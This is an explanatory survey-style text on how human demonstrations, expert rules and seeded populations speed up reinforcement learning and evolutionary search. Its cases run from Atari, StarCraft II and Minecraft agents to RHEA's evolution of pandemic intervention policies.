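"Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations" tested its method, DQfD, on 42 Atari games. A person played each game between 3 and 12 times, producing between 5,574 and 75,472 recorded steps per game. The main comparison was a strong Q-learning program with the same type of network but no demonstrations. DQfD scored higher over the first million steps in 41 of the 42 games. The comparison program took 83 million steps on average to catch up, and its mean score never exceeded DQfD's.

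The evidence about final results is more mixed, though still favourable. DQfD beat the person's best attempt in 14 games, while a program that only imitated the person did worse than the person in every game. In Road Runner, where agents learn to exploit the scoring in a way that differs greatly from human play, DQfD led a learner without demonstrations for the first 36 million steps, and the two were equal after that. The demonstrations made a more lasting difference in games where rewards are hard to find. In Private Eye, DQfD scored about 40,900 points, compared with 15,800 for the best earlier learning program, and in Pitfall it was the first program to earn a positive score.

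DQfD depends on good demonstrations because its extra term treats every recorded action as correct. Song and colleagues tested this on Montezuma's Revenge by mixing recordings of a skilled policy with random play. DQfD did well when all the data came from the skilled policy, got worse when a fifth was random, and failed when half was random, as did cloning. Hy-Q, which doesn't rely on the recorded actions being correct, learned more than ten times as fast as a specialised exploration method on all three mixtures. The skilled policy was itself a trained program, so these tests show the effect of varying data quality but not the effect of the particular mistakes that people make.

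### Starting closer to the reward

Demonstrations can also help a learner that never copies any actions. Salimans and Chen started their agent near the end of a recorded game, where one jump is enough to reach the reward. Once at least 20% of its attempts matched the person's score from that point, they moved the start back a little, and they repeated this until the agent played from the beginning. In the 20-choice task, the agent would first learn the last choice, then the last two, and so on, with only one new choice to discover at each stage. The total practice grows roughly with the square of the number of choices, so the agent would need about 400 steps instead of a million. They confirmed this growth experimentally on a version of the task where one wrong step means falling off a cliff.

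For Montezuma's Revenge, Salimans and Chen recorded a single game that scored 71,500. They describe themselves as novices and used a tool that let them rewind after mistakes. Their agent scored 74,500. It collected more diamonds than they had, and it used a key that they hadn't known reappears after a while. DQfD had scored 4,740 by copying and practising from the start of the game. The demonstration solved the problem of finding rewards, but training the new agent still took about 50 billion frames of play and 128 GPUs for two weeks, and Salimans and Chen had the resources for only one such run.

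Their method also needs a simulator that can restore any moment of a recorded game, which nobody can do with a hospital or a physical robot. It didn't work for Gravitar and Pitfall, where they couldn't find suitable training settings. The agent's skill was also fragile. Its average score dropped to 10,000 when the game repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. Such disturbances also lower people's scores, though less severely by the researchers' account.

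Jump-start reinforcement learning (Uchendu and colleagues) gets a similar effect without restoring saved moments. An existing policy, the guide, plays the first h steps of each attempt, and the learner plays the rest. At first the guide plays nearly the whole attempt. Whenever their combined performance passes a threshold, h gets smaller, until the learner plays alone. The guide can be a clone, an older controller or a hand-written script, because it only needs to choose actions.

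This method needs weaker coverage than Hy-Q. The guide has to reach the states that a good policy would visit, but it doesn't have to act well in them, because the learner works out the actions. Uchendu and colleagues prove that under this condition the practice needed grows only polynomially with the length of the task, even if the learner explores by occasionally acting at random. Without a guide, the practice such a learner needs can grow exponentially.

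The experiment compared several methods on a simulated robot arm that earns a reward only for lifting one particular object from a table. Each learner could practise for up to 100,000 steps. The figures are success rates averaged over repeated runs.

| Demonstrations | Cloning alone | Pretraining, then practice (AW-Opt) | Q-learning with demonstrations in its data (QT-Opt) | The same Q-learning with a guide |
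|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 44% | 29% | 54% |
| 200 | 16% | 44% | 44% | 52% |
| 2,000 | 30% | 42% | 15% | 52% |
| 20,000 | 48% | 55% | 27% | 55% |

The guide helped most when demonstrations were scarce. With 20,000 demonstrations, pretraining followed by practice did as well as the guided learner, and cloning alone did nearly as well. None of these learners started from scratch, but Q-learning with only 20 demonstrations in its data comes fairly close. On an easier task, where lifting any object counts, this learner never succeeded, while the same program with a guide succeeded 91% of the time. The guide was a cloned policy that succeeded only 19% of the time, so a poor policy was enough to get the learner started.

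A guide can also hinder learning. Uchendu and colleagues give the example of a guide that stands still in a maze, which would make learning slower than random exploration. In a simulated door-opening task with the full set of recordings, adding a guide lowered the average score from 50 to 29. *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that each time the guide hands over control earlier, the learner suddenly faces different starting states. With algorithms that learn only from their latest attempts, such as the widely used PPO, this can disrupt what the learner has already learned.

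### Writing an expert's rules into the network

Someone who can explain a task may not need to demonstrate it at all. Silva and Gombolay (2019), in *Encoding Human Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning*, turn a person's if-then rules directly into the starting weights of a network. Each rule becomes a node with the output

D = σ[α(w · X − c)]

X contains the inputs, w selects the ones the rule uses, c is the threshold, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. α sets how sharply the node switches between yes and no.

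Their example rule for cart-pole is to push left if the cart is to the right of the centre and otherwise push right. Position is the first of the four inputs and the centre is 0, so w is [1, 0, 0, 0] and c is 0. If the cart is at position 2 and α is 1, D is about 0.88, so the network pushes left with a probability of about 0.88 and right with a probability of about 0.12. The rule is a weak strategy because it ignores the pole. But every input has its own adjustable weight, and training can raise the weight of the pole's angle from zero if that earns more reward.

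In a small StarCraft II task, a network that started from such rules earned more than twice the average reward of the alternatives. One alternative, which first imitated the same rules and then practised, did no better than the rules themselves. On cart-pole the rules made little difference because standard methods already solve it. Silva and Gombolay also asked untrained people to write rules for a simulated wildfire task. Networks that started from these rules earned over 80% more reward than the baselines at the start and over 60% more after training. This is one of the few tests in which ordinary people provided the human contribution and the benefit remained after training.

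Silva and Gombolay's method works only if the person can state the rules in terms of the network's inputs, which is easy with a cart's position but not with the pixels from a camera. They also limited the method to tasks with a fixed list of actions. A few rules make a very small network, which may be unable to represent a better strategy, so they let the network add nodes where the existing ones no longer clearly favor one action.

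### How much human data mattered in StarCraft II

StarCraft II combines most of the difficulties above. Players gather resources, construct buildings and command an army in real time, with only partial information about the opponent. A game takes thousands of actions, each chosen from about 10²⁶ possibilities. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepMind's program AlphaStar, which used human games in three ways.

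First, it cloned the players in 971,000 recorded games. Second, during reinforcement learning it paid a KL penalty, a cost that grows as its action probabilities move away from those of the clone. One common version of this penalty is

KL = Σ π_H(a | s) log [π_H(a | s) / π(a | s)]

The sum runs over the actions, π_H is the cloned policy and π is the current one. If both policies choose flying units 10% of the time, the penalty is zero. If the current policy chooses them only 1% of the time, the penalty is about 0.14, and it keeps growing as that probability approaches zero. Third, AlphaStar sometimes received extra reward for following a strategy from a randomly chosen human game, such as the order in which the player built the first 20 units and buildings.

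Vinyals and colleagues explain why starting with an agent trained to imitate humans may not be enough. Suppose the agent has learned to fight well with ground units. If it starts to build flying units, it will lose more often at first, because it doesn't yet know how to use them. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes it back to ground units, and it soon stops trying anything else. The penalty and the extra rewards keep the other human strategies in use long enough for the agent to get good at them.

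The experiments measured the effect by adding one kind of human data at a time in a simplified setting with one map, one of the three playable races and 10 billion training steps. Each rating comes from 11,000 games.

| Human data | Elo rating | Expected score against the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 149 | |
| Cloning without reinforcement learning | 936 | 99% |
| Reinforcement learning from the cloned start | 1,020 | 62% |
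| The same with the KL penalty | 1,400 | 90% |
| The same with rewards for human strategies | 1,540 | 69% |

Without human data, the agent was weaker than the game's own "very easy" computer opponent, rated 418. Starting reinforcement learning from a cloned network raised the rating only 84 points above cloning alone, and the penalty added another 380. In this experiment, continuing to use human data during training helped much more than using it only to initialise the network.

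The result is about as strong as evidence for human data gets, but the experiment used a fixed amount of training, so it can't show how well the agent without human data would have done with a hundred times as much practice. The self-play agents that won at Dota 2, a comparably complicated game, didn't imitate human games. Vinyals and colleagues point out that these agents relied on hand-crafted rewards, a restricted choice of characters and some simplified rules, so people still contributed their knowledge of the game in another form.

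The penalty also has drawbacks. It needs a clone that plays well, and it discourages moves that people never make, whether good or bad, so designers have to choose its weight carefully. Developers of language models use a similar penalty, and some researchers see it as a safety measure. After 44 days of training, the full AlphaStar reached a remarkable but not superhuman level, rating above 99.8% of ranked human players, while the cloned version had rated above 84%.

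### Diamonds in Minecraft, with and without human data

The Minecraft results show how risky it is to conclude that a task needs human data. A player starts with nothing in a randomly generated world of blocks, collects wood, makes better and better tools, and eventually digs for diamonds. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) wanted to train an agent on the many hours of Minecraft videos on the internet. The videos don't show which keys the player pressed, so ordinary cloning wasn't possible.

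Baker and colleagues paid people to play while software recorded their keyboards and mice. They used just under 2,000 hours of these recordings to train a network to work out the player's actions from video. This is easier than choosing actions, because the network is also given the frames that come afterwards. If the inventory opens in the next frame, the player has just pressed the inventory key. The network identified about 91% of key presses correctly. They then used it to label 70,000 hours of internet video and trained a policy on the result by behavioural cloning.

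The clone could chop down trees, swim and hunt, but it was far from human level. In an hour of play it averaged 0.19 crafting tables, which players need for most other tools, while the paid players averaged 5.44. A crafting table takes a skilled player around 970 actions in a row, so compounding errors probably account for much of the gap. Reinforcement learning then improved the clone enough to make diamond tools, which take a skilled person more than 20 minutes and about 24,000 actions.

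Baker and colleagues described such tasks as impossible to learn from scratch. Their agent used a virtual mouse and keyboard at 20 actions per second, and collecting even one log took 60 consecutive attack actions. If a random policy attacks half the time, its chance of 60 attacks in a row is (1/2)⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion.

The following year, an algorithm called DreamerV3 collected diamonds without any human data. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023, published in Nature in 2025) reports that it was the first to do so, and that it used the same settings for more than 150 tasks. DreamerV3 learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and practises mostly inside these predictions, so it can try far more sequences of actions than it carries out in the real game.

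So human data weren't necessary for finding diamonds, but the two results don't form a controlled comparison. DreamerV3 could craft an item with a single command, while Baker and colleagues' agent had to drag materials around a menu with the mouse. The (1/2)⁶⁰ calculation applies to their interface and to purely random exploration, and DreamerV3 avoided both. Humans still helped DreamerV3, partly by designing a more convenient set of actions. The comparison does show that a better learning algorithm can make up for missing demonstrations in a task where they had seemed essential.

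The next version of Dreamer went back to human data, this time with physical robots in mind. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) trained Dreamer 4 on 2,500 hours of the paid players' recordings and didn't let it practise in the game. It learned a world model from the recordings, practised inside the model, and sometimes obtained diamonds when it played the real game with a mouse and keyboard. A half-trained robot can damage things, someone has to put the objects back after every attempt, and rewards are hard to supply in real time. None of this matters in Minecraft, so learning from scratch is an option. For a robot, recordings may be worth using even if unlimited practice would eventually produce an equally good policy.

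### Asking an expert during self-play

Demonstrations are much less promising in chess, because self-play already provides rewards and suitable opponents. But self-play takes a lot of games. In a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Sample Efficient Game Strategy Through Active Demonstrations*, Rajamäe (2026) estimates that AlphaZero played 6.3 million games before it passed the rating of Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion. Rajamäe investigated whether an AlphaZero-style program could learn from fewer games if it could ask an expert for a move when it was unsure.

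The program measured its uncertainty during tree search. It queried the expert when the estimated results of positions beyond its preferred move varied widely, and more than in other recent positions. Rajamäe tried two ways of using the answers. One agent adjusted its training targets so that its policy network would favour the expert's move. The other used a separate network that learned to distinguish the expert's moves from the agent's own, and its scores biased the search towards moves that looked like the expert's.

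In 200-game matches, both agents consistently beat a version trained only by self-play on the same number of samples, but Rajamäe considers the improvement small relative to the effort of getting the expert's answers. The agents queried the expert in uncertain positions, which were the right ones to choose because the agents' mistakes were concentrated there. The demonstrations improved the policy network's first suggestions. In uncertain positions, however, the search relied mainly on the value network's estimates of who was winning, so the better suggestions had little influence. When Rajamäe checked the moves with Stockfish, the search's top-ranked move in these positions was on average worse than the policy network's first suggestion.

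## How can evolution start from experts' solutions?

A reinforcement learner usually improves a single policy, so it has to blend whatever its demonstrators did. Evolution keeps a whole population and can start from many experts' solutions at once, even if the experts disagree. The simplest way is to seed the first population with those solutions.

The main risk is that a few strong starting solutions take over the population. Suppose it contains one good expert solution and 99 poor random ones. A common way to choose a parent is to draw two members at random and keep the better one. If copies of the expert's solution make up a fraction p of the population, this method picks a copy with probability 1 − (1 − p)². Without crossover or mutation, the share of copies rises from 1% to nearly half in six generations and to more than 99% in nine, leaving almost no other solutions to combine with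 the expert's.

Researchers call this premature convergence. The solutions in the population become identical or very similar before the search has properly explored the alternatives. According to *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018), a population in this state has no benefit, and at worst the algorithm makes small local changes to one solution with the overhead of maintaining many near-copies of it.

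In *Using Case Retrieval to Seed Genetic Algorithms*, Oman and Cunningham (1997) varied how much of the starting population was seeded with solutions to earlier problems. One task was to find a short route through 100 cities, using seeds from solved problems that each shared about a quarter of their cities with the new one. When seeds filled the whole population, the search settled far too quickly on poorer routes. With 25%, 50% or 75% seeds, all 15 tests began with significantly shorter routes than random populations did, and eight ended with significantly shorter ones. On the first of the five problems, seeded runs needed 25% to 37% fewer generations to beat the unseeded result.

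The same approach failed on a second task, scheduling jobs on factory machines. The seeded populations usually started ahead, but the unseeded ones soon caught up. Oman and Cunningham attribute the difference between the tasks to how well offspring inherit their parents' quality. Good routes tended to have good offspring, presumably because a mixture of two short routes keeps many of their short stretches. A schedule's quality was a poor predictor of its offspring's quality, so the head start was soon lost. Whether offspring inherit quality can be tested with little computation before seeding, by crossing some good solutions and checking whether the results are still good.

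*Seeding the Initial Population of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms* (Friedrich and Wagner, 2014), a larger study, tested two kinds of seeds with five algorithms on 48 artificial problems. Seeding made the final result significantly better in 113 comparisons and significantly worse in 91. These comparisons counted the computation that produced the seeds as part of the seeded runs. When Friedrich and Wagner did not count it, seeding almost always helped. Experts' solutions resemble this second case because they use none of the search's computation, but the study's seeds came from a strong optimiser and may have been much better than what people would supply.

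### Advice as a piece of network

In an older method, players give advice to the evolving robots in NERO. Yong, Stanley and colleagues, in *Incorporating Advice into Neuroevolution of Adaptive Agents*, convert each if-then rule into a node that switches on when the rule's conditions hold. If a rule has two conditions, for example, each can have a weight of 1 and the node a threshold of 1.5, so the node switches on only when both hold.

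In the original experiments, only 20 of the 50 robots received this piece, although the textbook describes it as going into every network. The software took the best network from each of the top five species, which are groups of networks with similar structures. It added the advice, made four slightly mutated copies of each network, and replaced the 20 worst robots with these copies, while the other 30 kept what they had learned.

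NEAT, the evolutionary method behind NERO, also limits takeover through fitness sharing, which usually means dividing each network's fitness by the size of its species. In a species of 20 networks that each score 10, each network's shared fitness is 0.5, while a network that scores 4 in a species of two gets 2. This gives a new kind of network time to improve before it has to compete with a large group of established ones.

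The player can also assign the advice a confidence level from 0 to 1. At 0.5, the advice has a 50% chance of being open to mutation each time a network reproduces, and at 1 it never changes.

In the experiment with the wall and the flag, the robots had already learned to approach a flag but had never encountered a wall. Their performance score was based on how many of the 50 robots reached the flag in time. By generation 450, it was about 11 without advice and 13 with full-confidence advice. Advice may therefore have led to a higher level of performance as well as faster learning, but the difference was small and the scores were averages of only three runs.

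When the flag moved and the advice to go right became wrong, robots without advice needed over 200 more generations to adapt than those with it. Robots with half-confidence advice adapted faster than those with full-confidence advice, because evolution could alter the rule. This suggests that a wrong rule can still be useful if most of its structure is right and the search can change the rest.

Some knowledge is easier to show than to write down. *Interactive Neuroevolution* describes how a NERO player can drive a robot along a path while the software records it. The software then trains a network to copy the first segment of the path, then the first two, and so on. It writes the learned weights back into the network's genetic code so that the network's offspring inherit them, which is known as Lamarckian inheritance. RHEA's central idea is also to copy behaviour first and then evolve the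 copy, but it applies this to complete solutions from many experts.

### The four steps of RHEA

Meyerson, Francon and colleagues (2024) introduced RHEA in *Unlocking the Potential of Global Human Expertise*. They wanted a method that could use expertise in any form, handle conflicting goals, and trace each final solution back to the people whose ideas it used. It has four steps:

1. Define the problem as contexts, actions and outcomes. In a pandemic, the context might be a region's recent case numbers, the actions its restrictions, and the outcomes its future cases and the cost of the restrictions. A predictor φ estimates the outcomes.
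2. Gather solutions from experts, by an open call or by approaching them directly. Each solution is a working program, or prescriptor, that recommends actions for any context. Experts don't have to share the private data they used to build it.
3. Distil each solution into a neural network of a standard form.
4. Evolve the networks, using the predictor to score them.

For expert i, distillation looks for the network weights θᵢ that minimise

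(1/n) Σⱼ ‖ πᵢ(qⱼ) − π̂ᵢ(κ(qⱼ, πᵢ(qⱼ), φ); θᵢ) ‖₁

Here πᵢ is the expert's program and π̂ᵢ is the network that copies it. Each qⱼ is one of n queries, such as a place and a range of dates. The function κ turns the query, the expert's answer and the predictor's forecast into the network's standard inputs. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of recommendations. If the expert recommends strictness levels of 3, 0 and 2 for three restrictions and the network outputs 2, 0 and 2.5, the error is 1 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.5.

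Because κ uses πᵢ(qⱼ), the training contexts follow from the expert's own decisions, so one mistake by the copy can lead to others, as in behavioural cloning. Evolution can correct some of these mistakes because it scores each network on the contexts its own recommendations produce. But it can't restore information that never reached the network, and Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that distillation may work poorly if an expert's program relies on outside data that the standard inputs don't reflect.

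### How the copies evolve

All the networks have the same layout, so the program can write the weights of each as a list of numbers. A simple form of crossover takes each number from one parent or the other at random. Parents with weights (0.8, −0.2, 1.1) and (0.1, 0.5, −0.4) might produce (0.8, 0.5, −0.4). Mutation then changes some of the numbers slightly, perhaps turning 0.5 into 0.56.

This might not work, because two networks can behave alike while using the same position in the list for different purposes, so a child could end up with parts that don't fit together. In the pandemic experiment, however, Meyerson and colleagues found that a child's cost usually fell between those of its parents. Oman and Cunningham's test requires this kind of inheritance.

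Selection is harder with two objectives, because a cheap policy with modest benefits and an expensive one with large benefits may both be worth keeping. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on at least one. The policies that no other dominates form the Pareto front. Moving from one of them to another always means doing worse on one objective.

RHEA selects policies with a standard algorithm called NSGA-II. Suppose it has to choose among these five:

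| Policy | Cost | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 5 |
| E | 8 | 10 |

B dominates C because it costs less and does more. No policy dominates A, B, D or E, so these four get the top rank. NSGA-II then sets them aside and ranks what remains, which gives C the second rank.

If only three policies can survive, NSGA-II has to drop one of the top four. It keeps A and E because they are the extremes, and chooses between B and D by crowding distance, which measures how far apart a policy's neighbours are. With each objective scaled from 0 to 1, B's neighbours, A and D, are 0.5 apart in cost and 0.5 in benefit, a total of 1. D's neighbours, B and E, are 0.75 and 0.6 apart, a total of 1.35. D is less crowded, so NSGA-II keeps it and drops B.

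This rule spreads the population across trade-offs, but it doesn't guarantee a variety of underlying ideas. In *Exploring the Population Dynamics of Evolutionary Algorithms using Gene Heritage*, Benecke (2026) traced every number in the final solutions back to the first population. On easy test problems, the vast majority of these numbers came from the seeds, and seeding helped a great deal. On UF1, a harder problem, Benecke seeded NSGA-II with two perfect solutions from opposite ends of the front. The average distance between the true front and the algorithm's solutions rose from 0.081 without seeds to 0.113 with them, because the population gathered near parts of the front and failed to cover the rest.

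Friedrich and Wagner also found that seeding can make an algorithm perform worse. On the nine problems of the LZ09 family, most of the algorithms they tested gained from seeding, but NSGA-II did significantly better with it in only 2 of 18 comparisons and significantly worse in 9. They couldn't explain why particular combinations of seeds, algorithm and problem worked or failed.

RHEA therefore needs further protection against takeover. In the pandemic run, 169 of the 200 starting networks were copies of experts' solutions and the other 31 were random. The proportion of copies was high, but they came from many teams with different methods. Meyerson and colleagues set the program to remove none of the population, so that every copy had a chance to reproduce. They also chose parents so that a team gained no advantage by submitting more programs.

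### A small example with three experts

Meyerson and colleagues first tried RHEA on an invented problem that is small enough to follow by hand. There are seven contexts, c₁ to c₇, and at least ten possible interventions, a₁, a₂ and so on. A policy chooses a set of interventions for each context, and each intervention costs 1. Only these sets have any value:

| Context | Interventions | Utility | Cost | Known to an expert? |
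|---|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ | a₁, a₂ | 1 | 2 | Yes, the first specialist |
| c₁ | a₁ to a₅ | 2 | 5 | No |
| c₁ | a₁ to a₆ | 3 | 6 | No |
| c₂ | a₃, a₄, a₅ | 1 | 3 | Yes, the second specialist |
| c₂ | a₁ to a₆ | 4 | 6 | No |
| c₂ | a₁ to a₄, and a₆ | 5 | 5 | No |
| Any | a₇ to a₁₀ | 1 | 4 | Yes, the generalist |

Every other set has a utility of 0, even a good set with one extra intervention. Each specialist recommends interventions in only one context, while the generalist recommends the same four in every context. Because the experts' choices form a simple grid of contexts and interventions, software can distill them exactly into rules or small networks.

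Evolution begins with the first specialist's interventions, {a₁, a₂}, which have a utility of 1 in context c₁. Crossover can add a₃, a₄ and a₅ from the second specialist, raising the utility to 2. These three interventions have no utility in c₁ on their own, so someone looking only at that context would have no reason to try them. Mutation then adds a₆, which no expert suggested, and raises the utility to 3.

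The next improvement comes from using the whole set in c₂, where a₁ to a₆ has a utility of 4. Combining the two specialists' ideas directly in c₂ would have failed because a₁ to a₅ has no utility there, so the search benefits from finding a₆ in the other context first. Finally, mutation drops a₅ in c₂, which raises utility from 4 to 5 and lowers cost from 6 to 5, so the new set dominates the old one.

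Starting from random sets is much harder. With 10 interventions there are 2¹⁰ possible sets, so a random set has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching a particular useful combination. With 50 interventions, the chance is about 1 in 10¹⁵. Near misses score zero, so the scores don't show when the search is close. Adding interventions affects RHEA much less. Once it has a₁ to a₅, a mutation that adds one missing intervention at random has a 1 in 5 chance of picking a₆ with 10 interventions and a 1 in 45 chance with 50.

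### Mixtures, ensembles and learning from scratch

Mixtures of experts and weighted ensembles are older ways to combine experts. A mixture of experts chooses which expert to follow in each context. It can use a specialist in c₁ and c₂ and the generalist elsewhere, but it can never recommend a₁ through a₅ together in c₁, because no expert does. A weighted ensemble combines the experts the same way in every context, which is worse here because adding the generalist's interventions to a specialist's makes both worthless.

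Adding up utility and cost over the seven contexts shows how much this matters.

| Method | Lowest cost for a total utility of 7 | Highest possible utility |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble | 28 | 7 |
| Mixture of experts | 25 | 7 |
| RHEA | 10 | 13 |

The ensemble gets its 7 by following the generalist everywhere. The mixture saves 3 by using the specialists in c₁ and c₂. RHEA gets 5 of its 7 from c₂.

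RHEA found the entire Pareto front in all 100 trials at each number of interventions. Plain evolution, which started from random rules, did not reliably find the entire front even with 10 interventions, and it did much worse as the number grew.

Meyerson and colleagues also tested multi-objective reinforcement learning, which looks for policies that make different trade-offs between goals. With 10 interventions, all three recent algorithms they tried did worse than plain evolution. With 30 and 50, they could run only GPI-LS, which again found less of the Pareto front than plain evolution. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that evolution can recombine useful blocks, while the reinforcement learners struggle when nothing signals gradual improvement.

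None of these reinforcement learners received the experts' solutions, so the result provides little evidence about how RHEA would compare with one that had demonstrations or used the experts as guides. Such help has worked best when random actions rarely find rewards. The mixture and the ensemble did have the experts' solutions, but neither could alter them. A closer comparison would be a method that builds the best mixture and then searches for improvements to it. Meyerson and colleagues raise the related possibility of using evolution to recombine solutions and another method to make local improvements.

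### How much the example proves

The example shows how recombination can beat each expert, but not how often real problems work this way. Meyerson and colleagues wrote both the three experts and the utility function, which they designed to contain the difficulties that RHEA is meant to overcome. Together, the experts' solutions included every useful intervention except a₆, which a single mutation could add. The program also put these solutions back into the population in every generation, so it couldn't lose them.

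Without the second specialist, a mutation would have to add three particular interventions at once to get from {a₁, a₂} to {a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄, a₅} in c₁, since adding only one or two of them brings no benefit. There are 56 ways to choose three from the remaining eight, or 17,296 if there are 50 interventions in total. The search could still succeed, but RHEA would lose much of its advantage. Testing RHEA with experts removed, or with experts whose ideas were mostly wrong, would show how much the result depends on this convenient set.

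Some real policies work only in combination. Meyerson and colleagues cite an analysis of US subsidies for green hydrogen, which found that the subsidies would increase carbon emissions unless the Treasury adopted three rules. It seems less realistic that one superfluous measure would wipe out the entire benefit of the others. If a nearly right policy does nearly as well as the right one, evolution from scratch can build on it, and RHEA's advantage should be smaller.

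The paper also offers a theoretical argument, based on the size of the jumps a search has to make. A jump is a set of changes that pays off only when they all happen together. On a benchmark called OneJumpZeroJump, mathematicians have proved that the time NSGA-II needs to find the full front is at most on the order of

N² nᵏ / Θ(k)ᵏ

N is the population size, n the size of the problem and k the size of the jump. Θ(k) is a quantity that grows in proportion to k. The nᵏ term matters most. For n = 50, it rises from 50 when k is 1 to 125,000 when k is 3, and the denominator offsets only part of that increase. Adding a₃, a₄ and a₅ to {a₁, a₂} by mutation would take a jump of size three, but one crossover with the second specialist can add all three.

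Meyerson and colleagues describe good experts as "conceptually analogous" to a smaller jump size, but this is only an analogy. The experts place part of the population on the far side of a gap that remains as wide as before. The bound applies to one artificial benchmark and needs a sufficiently large population. Because it is an upper limit on the time required, it can't prove that a search from random solutions must be slow. The experiments are better evidence that the experts helped.

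Meyerson and colleagues name three situations in which RHEA would not help. In the first, the problem is so easy that no expert input is needed. The example of Go suggests that "easy" should depend on how much practice is available, since Go is hard for people, yet AlphaGo Zero mastered it without human games. With a fast and accurate predictor, evolution from scratch might also catch up with RHEA given enough time, although odds of one in 10¹⁵ would require more computation than most projects have.

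RHEA would also fail on a hard problem for which no useful and diverse experts exist. Diversity matters because a hundred near-copies of one good strategy would give crossover little to combine. The last obstacle arises before any computation, if the experts cannot agree on which contexts and actions to consider. An economist and an epidemiologist might both have good ideas about closing schools, but RHEA can combine their programs only if both describe the situation and the available choices in the same terms.

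## Did evolution from expert solutions find better pandemic policies?

Meyerson and colleagues invented both the experts and the problem in their small example. For a harder test, they used programs that other people had written for a real pandemic. The programs came from the XPRIZE Pandemic Response Challenge, a $500,000 competition that ran from late 2020 to early 2021. XPRIZE, which offers large cash prizes for solving global problems, ran it with Cognizant, the technology company where the RHEA team works. The team says in an award application that it helped design the competition, but RHEA did not compete in it.

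Teams first wrote programs to predict COVID-19 cases. XPRIZE's *Challenge Guidelines* (2020) allowed at most 50 teams to continue to a second phase, in which they wrote prescriptors. A prescriptor receives a place, a range of dates and the relative cost of each intervention, and recommends a daily schedule for 12 interventions. These include closing schools and workplaces, limiting gatherings, restricting travel, tracing contacts and requiring masks. Each intervention has a level from 0 (no measure) up to 2, 3 or 4. There are about 10⁶²⁰ possible 90-day schedules for one place, so no program can check them all.

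The competition attracted 102 teams from 23 countries, and the prescriptors had to work in 235 countries and regions. According to Pennic (2021), in *Cognizant and XPRIZE Announce Finalists For $500k COVID-19 Pandemic Response Competition*, 48 teams from 17 countries reached the second phase. Cognizant's *Phase 2*, a technical report on the judging, lists only 22 teams behind the 169 prescriptors that RHEA used. These teams' methods varied widely, from simple decision rules to models of how the disease spreads. Some teams used machine learning or evolution themselves, so the "human expertise" includes solutions that people found with a lot of help from computers.

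### Scoring policies that nobody can try

A government can follow only one schedule at a time. It would take three months to see the results of a 90-day schedule, and by then the pandemic would have changed. Evolution has to compare thousands of schedules, including some very bad ones that would be irresponsible to try on real people.

The solution was surrogate-assisted prescription, which Miikkulainen, Francon and colleagues had already applied to the pandemic, without using experts' policies, in *From Prediction to Prescription* (2020). They trained a predictor on records of past cases and restrictions, then evolved prescriptors that scored well according to the predictor. In the full method, someone uses the best prescriptor in the real world, adds the results to the records and repeats the process. No government was using their prescriptors, but the restrictions governments imposed still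 supplied new data.

The predictor estimates a daily growth factor,

R̂ = (1 − g(A)) h(r)

R̂ is roughly tomorrow's seven-day average of new cases divided by today's, apart from a correction for people who have already had the disease. A contains the interventions for each of the past 21 days, and r contains the growth factors for those days. The function h estimates the growth factor without restrictions, and g, which lies between 0 and 1, is the share of it that restrictions remove. If h is 1.2 and g is 0.25, R̂ is 0.9, so the average falls by 10% in a day.

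Both functions are small neural networks. The researchers also built in one piece of human knowledge, that stricter measures can never raise the predicted number of cases. Even evolution that started from random networks therefore benefited from some expertise about epidemics.

To forecast 90 days, the program feeds each day's prediction back in as input, so errors can build up. If the growth factor is 1% too high every day, the forecast for the last day is about 2.4 times what it should be. In a May 2020 test, an early version of the predictor misjudged total cases over 14 days by an average of 42% across 20 countries. The predictor was still the best of the five methods that Miikkulainen and colleagues compared. The errors may matter less when choosing between two policies in the same place, since both forecasts could be wrong in the same direction.

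The uncertainty of the forecasts often grew sharply when a policy lifted most restrictions, because few countries had yet done that after a first wave. The predictor also forecast far fewer cases during Italy's March 2020 lockdown than occurred. Miikkulainen and colleagues suggest that Italians may have followed the rules less strictly at that point than people in the countries that supplied most of the data.

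### The experiment and its measures

Meyerson and colleagues ran RHEA for 100 generations, starting from the 169 copied prescriptors and 31 random networks, and repeated the experiment ten times. The networks had to prescribe interventions for 90 days from February 12, 2021, in the 20 countries and regions with the most deaths. Each network received one score for predicted cases and another for cost. Cost was the sum of the levels of all 12 interventions, averaged over the days, and could be at most 34.

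The study compared RHEA with unevolved copies of the experts' prescriptors, with random networks, and with evolution from 200 random networks. The last used the same settings as RHEA, so only the starting population differed.

The copies did much better than random networks, and evolution improved both starting populations. RHEA had the best result on all five measures.

| Measure | What it means | Result |
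|---|---|---|
| Domination rate | The share of the experts' Pareto front that a method improves on, with lower cost or fewer cases and no loss on the other | About 75% for RHEA, and less for evolution from scratch |
| Maximum case reduction | The largest cut in predicted cases that a method offers over an expert's policy at no extra cost | Largest for RHEA |
| Hypervolume improvement | How much a method enlarges the whole area of cost and case combinations that the experts' front dominates | Largest for RHEA |
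| Uniform preference | The share of all budgets from 0 to 34 for which the method supplies the closest policy on the combined front | Highest for RHEA |
| Empirical preference | The same share, but giving more weight to budgets close to what governments were really imposing | Nearly 100% for RHEA |

The combined front contains the policies that remain after pooling every method's solutions and removing the dominated ones. Suppose an expert's policy and one of RHEA's both cost 15, but the expert's leads to 1,000 predicted cases a day and RHEA's leads to 990. The expert's policy drops out, so a government with a budget of 15 counts as preferring RHEA. It would count the same way if RHEA's policy led to only 100 cases. The near-100% figure therefore shows that RHEA had the better policy at almost every cost governments were likely to choose, but not how much better it was. The maximum case reduction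 measures the size of an improvement, but only at the point where it is largest.

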